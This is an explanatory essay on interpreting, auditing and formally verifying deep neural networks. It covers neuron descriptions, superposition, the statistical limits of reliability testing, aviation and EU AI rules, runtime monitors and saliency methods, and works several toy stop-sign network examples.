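# Putting the learned representations of deep networks into words, auditing them, and proving their conclusions

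## What learned features, explanations and guarantees are

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose how many layers there are and how they connect, but a training procedure sets the numbers that determine what each layer responds to. It compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusts millions or billions of these numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs roughly match. During training, the network comes to encode properties of its inputs that help to produce the right output, perhaps a curve, a colour or the language of a sentence. Researchers call these properties features. No list of them exists because no programmer wrote them. Bykov (2026) writes in *Explaining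 Representations In Deep Neural Networks* that it remains generally unknown which concepts image-recognition networks encode and how these enter into decisions.

This ignorance matters most where mistakes can kill people. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea of trust from the car and aircraft industries, where trust rests on two processes. Before a product enters service, its manufacturer shows a certification authority that it meets a set of requirements. If the product later does something unexpected, investigators have to be able to explain why. For neural networks, the corresponding research fields are formal verification, which tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a requirement, and interpretability, which tries to find out what goes on inside the network. How far interpretability can help verification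 is an open question. It depends on whether people can put learned features into words, or have a program check them, and whether the result can support a proof.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A layer consists of neurons, each of which holds one number. To compute this number, the program multiplies every number in the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Most layers then apply an activation function to the sum. A popular one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

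A toy network, for example, might decide whether a photograph shows a stop sign. Its three inputs, each between 0 and 1, are the redness of the object (x1), its eight-sidedness (x2) and the brightness of the background (x3). One hidden layer with two neurons, h1 and h2, lies between the inputs and the output.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1)
y  = 2·h1 − h2
```

The network classifies an input as a stop sign when y exceeds 0.5. For the input (1, 0.9, 0.2), a very red and nearly perfect octagon against a dark background, h1 is 0.9 and h2 is 0.2, so y is 1.6 and the network classifies it as a stop sign.

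The list (0.9, 0.2) is the hidden layer's activation, meaning the numbers the layer produces for this input. The representation is how such numbers encode the input. Here the first neuron encodes something like "red and eight-sided" and the second something like "red, on a bright background". Training could well produce the second neuron if most red objects against a bright sky in the example photographs were balloons or advertisements.

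The toy network is easier to interpret than a real one because its inputs have names, from which anyone can work out what the hidden neurons respond to. A real network receives raw pixels or fragments of text without such names, and its layers hold thousands of neurons.

### Features, directions and superposition

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively used the third. The second suits anyone who wants to describe features in words, but they pointed out that it excludes properties people do not yet understand. If AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned a chemical regularity that chemists have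 not yet noticed, that regularity would not count as a feature. It is safer to use the word for any property of the input that a network has learned to encode, whether or not the property has a name.

A feature can also span several neurons. The pair (h1, h2) is a point in a plane, and y grows as that point moves in the direction (2, −1). The output layer therefore uses a direction across both neurons. Much interpretability research assumes that large networks also encode features as directions in the space of activations.

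Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, fragments of program code and proper names, depending on the context. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data. In one of them, five features of differing importance had to share two dimensions. When the features occurred together most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in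 a pentagon. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its neighbours, and the network has to tolerate or filter out the false reading. Interference stays low when features are rare, because they seldom occur together, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks, and it remains unclear. If it does carry over, single neurons will often be the wrong units to describe.

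### A description, an audit finding and a proved statement

The sentence "This network recognises stop signs by their colour and shape" could describe the network's features, report the finding of an audit or informally summarise a theorem. These three kinds of claim differ in logical form, and therefore in what would refute them.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, spelled out the form of a description. Let a be a neuron, E the description and Q a finite set of test inputs. The claim is then:

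> For every input q in Q, a is active if and only if q fits E.

Testers check this with two separate measures. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the neuron is active. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the description. The team applied both measures to 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. These were drawn from the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored best in an earlier automatic test. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, so about half of the inputs that activated a neuron fell outside its description. Current practice adds a causal measure. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a description must also match what the model writes when an experimenter artificially strengthens the feature.

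An audit looks for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a trained model and reports evidence. Its typical finding is a claim of existence:

> Among the inputs tried, there is an x on which the model does B.

An auditor of the stop-sign network might try the input (1, 0.7, 1), a red and somewhat worn octagon in front of a bright sky. Then h1 is 0.7, h2 is 1 and y is only 0.4, so the network misses the sign. The auditor can also run the same input again while holding h2 at 0.2, the value it takes against a dark background. Now y is 1.2 and the answer changes to "stop sign", which is good evidence that the background neuron caused the miss.

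An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its tests may have missed a failure. An auditor who used only photographs of shaded streets, for example, would not have found this one. Audit results also depend on access. Without permission to look inside the model or change its activations, the auditor could have reported the miss but not its cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural testing can do for AI governance, uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between what statutes assume verifiers can check and what they can check with the access they have.

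A proved statement covers a whole set of inputs, including those that nobody has tried:

> For every input x in the set S, the network's output satisfies P.

Together, S and P make up a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do, in a form that a program can check. *NLP Verification* (2024) applies the idea to networks that process language, again with the aim that the output has the desired properties for every possible input. For the stop-sign network, let S contain every input whose redness and eight-sidedness are both at least 0.9, and let P be the answer "stop sign". On S, h1 is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and h2 is at most 1, so y is at least 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. This is above the threshold, so P holds throughout S, whatever the background brightness. If S also included objects with an eight-sidedness of 0.7, the statement would be false, and the auditor's photograph would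 be the counterexample. An audit can refute a proposed guarantee in this way, but it can establish one only if the auditor tries every input in S.

Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation for large networks. A 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues listed weaker results that still count as verification. An approximate guarantee gives a lower bound on the true answer, an upper bound, or both. A statistical guarantee limits the failure rate, with a stated confidence, for inputs drawn in the same way as those tested, but it doesn't give certainty about each input. Whether that is enough depends on how low the failure rate must be for the intended use.

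### Why a true description leaves other inputs open

Most descriptions start from examples. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and a person or a language model says what they have in common. Suppose the collection for h1 contains only perfect octagons. Then x2 is always 1, h1 equals x1, and the describer will conclude that the neuron measures redness. If the collection instead contains only purely red objects, h1 equals x2, and the same neuron seems to measure eight-sidedness. Each description is true of its own collection but fails on other inputs, because h1 is 0 for both a bright red ball with an eight-sidedness of 0 and a perfect green octagon.

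The same thing happens in real networks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were about events and opened with a date, while those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Across four collections, the neurons that the team examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Two annotators independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for real neurons, 82% of the sets for directions chosen at random, and 14% of the random sets of sentences. A convincing pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron meant anything in particular. Newer automatic methods still have this problem. According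 to *Circuit Insights* (2025), when a feature responds to several kinds of input, its description largely depends on which kind appears among the top examples.

Researchers can catch this error by testing a description on further collections. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such a test doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. To test for use in GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues swapped activations, much as the auditor did with h2. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the value of a supposed "year" neuron with its value on a different input, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied.

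Even a perfect description of a feature is not enough to prove what the network will output. The statement "h1 is active exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1" follows from the definition of h1 and holds for every input. But it does not imply that the network answers "stop sign" whenever h1 is active, or even when h1 is as high as 0.7, because the answer also depends on h2. A proof about the output needs equally exact statements about everything else that feeds into it, which is one more neuron in the toy network but may be most of the network in a large language model.

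Descriptions in ordinary language can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues discussed the description "years between 2000 and 2003" and observed that in English it is unclear whether this includes 2003. A human reader can tolerate the ambiguity, but a proof needs a rule that determines whether the description covers each case.

Researchers can give a description some of the generality of a theorem by proving a statement about the description itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied replacement networks, which researchers train alongside each layer of a language model to expose readable features. In five families of open models, small changes to the input that barely affected its meaning were enough to change the dominant features, and therefore the interpretation. To address this, they computed a proven upper limit on how far the replacement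 can depart from the original under such changes. They prove faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the network computed, but not that the model behaves safely.

### How the research agendas of 2015 to 2017 put the question

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Their example of successful verification was seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code had been fully checked against a formal specification. They noted some work on verifying neural networks, but said much more was needed before anyone could be highly confident that a learning system would meet its design criteria in realistic conditions.

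The article discussed learned features separately, under long-term validity. It asked how "learned representations of high-level human concepts" would generalise, or fail to, in radically new situations, and suggested that concepts a system had learned reliably might be used to define its tasks and constraints. It noted that little work had been done on this. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, contains nearly the same passage, but opens it with "Reliable generalization of concepts" where the article has strong guarantees for machine learning methods, so the two aims were evidently close enough for one to replace the other.

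In January 2017 Richard Mallah drew up a much more detailed map, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, for a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He thought that verifying a learning system required verifying the models it learned as well as the code that did the learning. Each type of algorithm might need separate study to see where it lacked "formalization, quantization, introspection, or proofs", and a proof would also have to allow for later changes as the system learned from new data. He put understanding the representations inside neural networks under a different heading, the transparency of "whiteboxes", meaning systems open to inspection, and called it a large need with a growing set of proposed solutions. He expected less for "blackboxes", where an operator could gain a coarse understanding of the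 model by varying the inputs or ranking them by importance. He also listed the option of building a simplified abstraction of a neural network and verifying safety constraints on that. The work he cited for this option also appeared under verification, so the map did link explaining a network to proving something about it, though only through a single reference.

Neither agenda offered a way to check the requirement itself. Russell and colleagues wrote that a verification theorem has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a theorem can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. No proof can rule out the second failure, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable". The stop-sign theorem is open to both failures. Mud on a real sign can lower its redness to 0.5, which takes the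 photograph out of the set S, so the theorem no longer covers it. The network will also always classify a red octagonal advertisement that scores 0.9 on both features as a stop sign, as the theorem guarantees, even though it isn't one.

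## What critical applications require and how far testing goes

The requirement ψ for a critical system usually contains a number. In civil aviation, the general aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flying hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target among them gives each condition an allowance of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one occurrence in a billion hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also describes catastrophic failures by their average probability per flight hour.

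*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, accumulates 10⁸ hours in 30 years. At the target rate, the chance that a given catastrophic failure happens at least once in that time is still about 10%, and an aircraft has many systems that can fail. Some other targets were stricter. For example, a safety-critical processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in 10¹² hours.

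The aviation figure officially excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption unreasonable because engineers treated every other risk numerically, but nobody knew how to show that software met a numerical requirement.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failing. If that probability is 5%, testers who see no failures in t hours can be 95% confident that the true failure rate of the system they tested is below λ.

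```
e^(−λt) = 0.05
t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ
for λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour:  t ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours ≈ 342,000 years
```

Testing a thousand copies day and night would take 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required total from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion hours of operation.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. They would wait 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Test budgets for such systems rarely paid for more than ten. The paper makes an exception for systems that receive few inputs, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs. If a system received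 only one input a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could do the equivalent work in 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't cover them.

A network that processes camera images at ten frames a second handles 36,000 images an hour, so a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour corresponds to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per image. If every frame were an independent trial and every dangerous misreading counted as a failure, testers would need to run about 10¹⁴ images without a failure to show that the network meets the target.

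Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could test for a shorter time, repair each fault they find and extrapolate. They used published data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent errors first and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

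Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. Any claim much stronger than this needs support from other sources, such as the design method, experience with similar products or a proof.

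The arithmetic has not changed since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that fast computers now allow enormous simulated tests, but that other doubts then limit the claim, such as whether testers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides which answers are correct. They also explained that what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. They had not proposed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand on what could be shown, although people often credited them with one.

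### What a statistical guarantee covers

The same formula is very useful for less demanding targets. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 independently drawn test images, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. This holds for a network of any size, and testers don't need to understand any of its features.

What they have bounded is an average, though. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, wrote it out:

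```
G = sum over all inputs x of  [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × Op(x)
```

Here Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x comes up in use. The guarantee therefore applies to a network under a particular profile. For example, suppose a sign-reading network errs on 0.01% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. If 1% of the images are foggy, its overall error rate is 0.06%. Where 20% are foggy, the same network has an error rate of 1%, about seventeen times as high.

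Random testing can also miss rare cases. If a dangerous situation makes up one image in a million, a random test set of 100,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none. The test will then measure the network's average accuracy correctly but not how it handles that situation.

A medical example shows how a learned feature can cause this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

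About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a network could predict pneumonia better by recognising the hospital. Networks could do this almost perfectly, partly by using details such as the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital reached an AUC of 0.86 on the combined test set. This was a research model, and researchers found the failure before any patient depended on it. More test images from the first two institutions would only have made the misleading figure more precise. The researchers needed images from a third hospital to see the problem, and could explain it only by examining what the network used.

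### What the rules ask for

The main rules for networks in aircraft, cars or other high-risk uses in the European Union rely on testing and documentation. None of them requires a mathematical proof, and they differ in how much explanation they require.

Aviation has the most detailed guidance. In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in a process that learns from data. According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency saw the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that training on samples would carry over to unseen data. The corresponding passage in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, refers instead to "an adequate level of confidence", which is a more modest and more realistic aim.

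EASA also wants developers, certifiers and accident investigators to have detailed explanations of how the model works, and pilots and air traffic controllers to have explanations they can use as they work. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list heatmaps for vision systems and rules extracted from networks among the possible techniques. They also describe a requirement for quantified bounds on how well a model generalises, and report that regulators are exploring formal methods as one way to comply. If a developer can't show well enough how the model works, EASA expects other measures to deal with the remaining risk.

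The agency also restricts which components may use networks. Aviation standards grade a component by the worst effect of its failure, from level A (catastrophic) through B and C to D (minor). In Issue 2, EASA said that it would at first accept no machine-learning component with level A or B items, and only level D for unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels. It cited limited experience and immature methods. The restriction is also consistent with the limits of testing. The usual allowance for a failure at level C is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies running at once could complete in about four months.

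EASA is still preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* announced a second proposal for 2026, which would add them to the regulations for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. That September, EASA (2026) summarised its approach for Asian and Pacific regulators and listed monitoring after deployment and validation evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions among the things to ask for.

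Manufacturers and regulators are also writing a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, up to level C. The draft defines safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds, so it mainly requires testing and a controlled development process. The first edition excludes human factors, which would include explanations for pilots. Publication has slipped from June 2026, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

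The committee could not reuse existing software tests unchanged. Testers of conventional aviation software measure how much of the program's structure their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can give 100% coverage.

The FAA also objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. Littlewood and Strigini quantified this concern in 1993. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all of n attempts, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that is 92%, far too low for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA would rather see measurements of the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in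 the input and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs. It has tried this approach on a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough for this level D function, which a pilot can ignore.

For cars, the main document is *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization on safety and AI in road vehicles. It extends two older standards, one on malfunctions and one on systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that their data suit those requirements, test the component and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Explanations and formal methods can support this argument, but most of the evidence comes from testing.

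The EU's AI Act is a law and applies far more widely. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set in advance. Article 86 lets people who are significantly affected by certain high-risk systems, for instance in a credit decision, demand an explanation from whoever used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but this doesn't obviously require anyone to find out what features the network learned.

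Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as lifts. The requirements apply to aircraft and cars only through those sectors' own rules, which is why EASA is writing its specifications.

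### Building a safe system around an unproved network

If neither tests nor proofs can show that a network is safe enough, engineers can still limit the harm its mistakes cause. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early projects keep the trained model fixed, use it only within a defined range of conditions, and design the rest of the system to depend less on the model.

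The reasoning goes into a safety case. NCC Group (2026) define an assurance case as evidence and arguments that support a claim, and in a safety case the claim is that the system is safe enough for its intended use. For a car in which a network chooses the speed, the claim might be that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane. This depends on several other claims: that the network rarely chooses a dangerous speed, that another device detects when it does, that the radar detects obstacles and that the brakes work. Each needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest. Bensalem and colleagues suggest an order for the work on the network itself. Developers first search for failures and for explanations that conflict with human perception, and attempt a formal proof only when they find no more of either. They then use data recorded in operation to check whether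 the estimates hold.

The device that notices a dangerous speed is a runtime monitor. Many times a second, it compares the free distance ahead with the distance the car needs to stop:

```
stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a)
v = 20 m/s, reaction time t = 0.5 s, braking a = 6 m/s²
stopping distance = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 m
```

If the free distance comes close to 43 metres, the monitor takes control from the network and a simple fallback program applies the brakes. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes this kind of design. Its advantage is that the proof covers only a few lines of arithmetic and holds whatever the network does.

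The monitor's guarantee holds only under its assumptions. On ice, braking may drop to 2 m/s², so the car needs 110 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 6 m/s² will act far too late. If the free distance comes from the same camera network that chooses the speed, one error can affect both the choice of speed and the monitor's check. The system also needs a safe state to fall back on, such as stopping, which a car can often do but an aircraft in flight cannot. Other monitors check whether an input resembles the training data. They can catch unfamiliar conditions that no simple formula describes, but deciding what is unfamiliar is itself a statistical judgement and can be wrong.

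A second network used as a backup can't be assumed to fail independently of the first. If each failed on one demand in 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail together on one in 10 billion. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this calculation misleads even for programs written by separate teams, because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of the first program makes a failure of the second more likely. Two networks trained on the same X-rays could easily learn the same shortcut.

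A simple fallback allows a different argument because it might contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby, in work that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 2011, analysed protection systems with two channels, either of which can bring about the safe state. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is at most the complex channel's probability of failure multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the complex channel is a network that misses one dangerous situation in 10,000, and the fallback has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. However, the network can't replace the simple channel. Bensalem and colleagues think a perfect learned model is unlikely to exist for any real-world task, since failures are too easy to find.

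### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that critical systems need models nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* (2019), she argued that an explanation produced after the fact must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong for the other 10%, and its users generally can't tell which those are.

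Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For many problems, many different models perform about equally well, and she argued that at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, was about as accurate on data from Florida. A program could check the three-rule model's answer for every possible defendant, so in this case an interpretable model also makes a proof easy. Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

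The choice of model also affects the available guarantees in other ways. In *The Care Label Concept*, Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021) designed labels for machine-learning methods, modelled on the care labels in clothes. For Markov random fields, a family of probabilistic models, they could take many ratings from theory. For example, one algorithm for these models always computes exact probabilities, though its running time can grow exponentially. For deep networks, they found no theoretical results distinguishing one type from another, so they rated individual trained networks by measured performance and robustness tests.

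One reply to Rudin is that critical fields already accept what they can't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it did. He concluded that demonstrated accuracy should come before explanation. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it relies entirely on trials, and a network's trial results may not carry over to new conditions as reliably as aspirin's. A network that has learned to read a hospital's X-ray markers, for example, may stop working when the hospital changes them.

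Another reply is that people may gain little from a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who saw a simple formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's answers, but no better at deciding when to follow them. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the details distracted them. This counts against transparency as a safeguard for the person using the model, but much less against its value to a certifier, who has more time and can use a program to check the rules.

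The hardest cases for Rudin are those with pixels or sound as inputs, since nobody knows a short list of rules for recognising a pedestrian. She pointed to networks that classify a picture of a bird, for example, by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training pictures, and that show the user which parts they matched. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested such a network and found that noise too faint for people to notice, or ordinary image compression, could drastically change which parts it treated as similar. The comparison is still part of the computation, as Rudin wanted, but the measure of similarity is learned like the network's other features, so someone still has to find out what it means.

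## Saliency maps: finding which parts of an input mattered

Investigators couldn't tell from the pneumonia network's performance on familiar hospitals that it might be using the hospital as a clue. To find such a shortcut, they have to know which parts of the X-ray affected the answer. A saliency map gives each part of an input, usually each pixel, a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. Software then draws the scores over the image as a heatmap. Most methods work on an already trained network, and many take only seconds.

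### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map comes from calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, asked how much the score S_c of a class c would change if one pixel of an image I₀ changed slightly. Near I₀, a linear function approximates the score, and its weights w answer the question:

```
S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b     where w = ∂S_c/∂I, computed at I₀
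saliency of a pixel = the largest |w| among its colour channels
```

The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses. In the stop-sign network, both hidden neurons are active at the input (1, 0.9, 0.2), so the gradient is (1, 2, −1). Adding 0.01 to the eight-sidedness raises y by 0.02, and adding 0.01 to the background brightness lowers y by 0.01.

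A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 without x. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input x and multiplies them by the distance travelled:

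```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα
```

Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The resulting scores, or attributions, always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0.9, 0.2), h1 stays at zero for the first 53% of the way and h2 for the first 83%, which gives:

```
redness:          1   × (2 × 0.474 − 0.167) ≈  0.78
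eight-sidedness:  0.9 × (2 × 0.474)         ≈  0.85
background:       0.2 × (−0.167)            ≈ −0.03
sum                                         =  1.60
```

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with learned features instead of pixels. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Each filter k produces a grid of numbers Aᵏ, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer and weights each feature map by its average effect on the class score:

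```
weight_k = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij
map      = ReLU( sum over k of weight_k × Aᵏ )
```

The final ReLU keeps only the places that count in favour of the class. The grid had 14 by 14 cells in the networks mainly used, so the heatmap is coarse, but it separates classes well. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for each class covers the matching animal.

### Several meanings of importance

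On the stop-sign network, every row of this table is a correct calculation for the same input:

| What the score measures | Redness | Eight-sidedness | Background brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in y per unit of a small increase (gradient) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Share of the difference from (0, 0, 0) (integrated gradients) | 0.78 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| Drop in y if the feature becomes 0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
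| Share of the difference from (1, 0, 1) (integrated gradients) | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The gradient gives the background as much weight as redness because y is equally sensitive to small changes in either. Integrated gradients from zero gives the background almost no weight because it is dark in this photograph and contributed little. Setting features to zero one at a time produces scores that add up to 3.2, twice the network's output, because the network needs both colour and shape, and removing either eliminates that output.

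The last row compares the sign with a red object that has no corners and stands in front of a bright sky. Redness is the same in both, so it gets no credit, and the dark background now counts in favour of the answer. Users of integrated gradients therefore have to choose what to compare the input with. The baseline for photographs is by convention a black image, which makes dark objects hard to credit because their pixels barely differ from it.

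Saliency methods disagree on real networks too. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, in which an experimenter covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is low, though higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method.

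Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method was right. If covering the highlighted pixels lowers the score, for instance, that may be because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. They therefore listed properties, or axioms, that any good method should satisfy and derived integrated gradients from them. Their claims that the method was unique did not fully hold up. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples, and proves four new uniqueness results under different sets of axioms.

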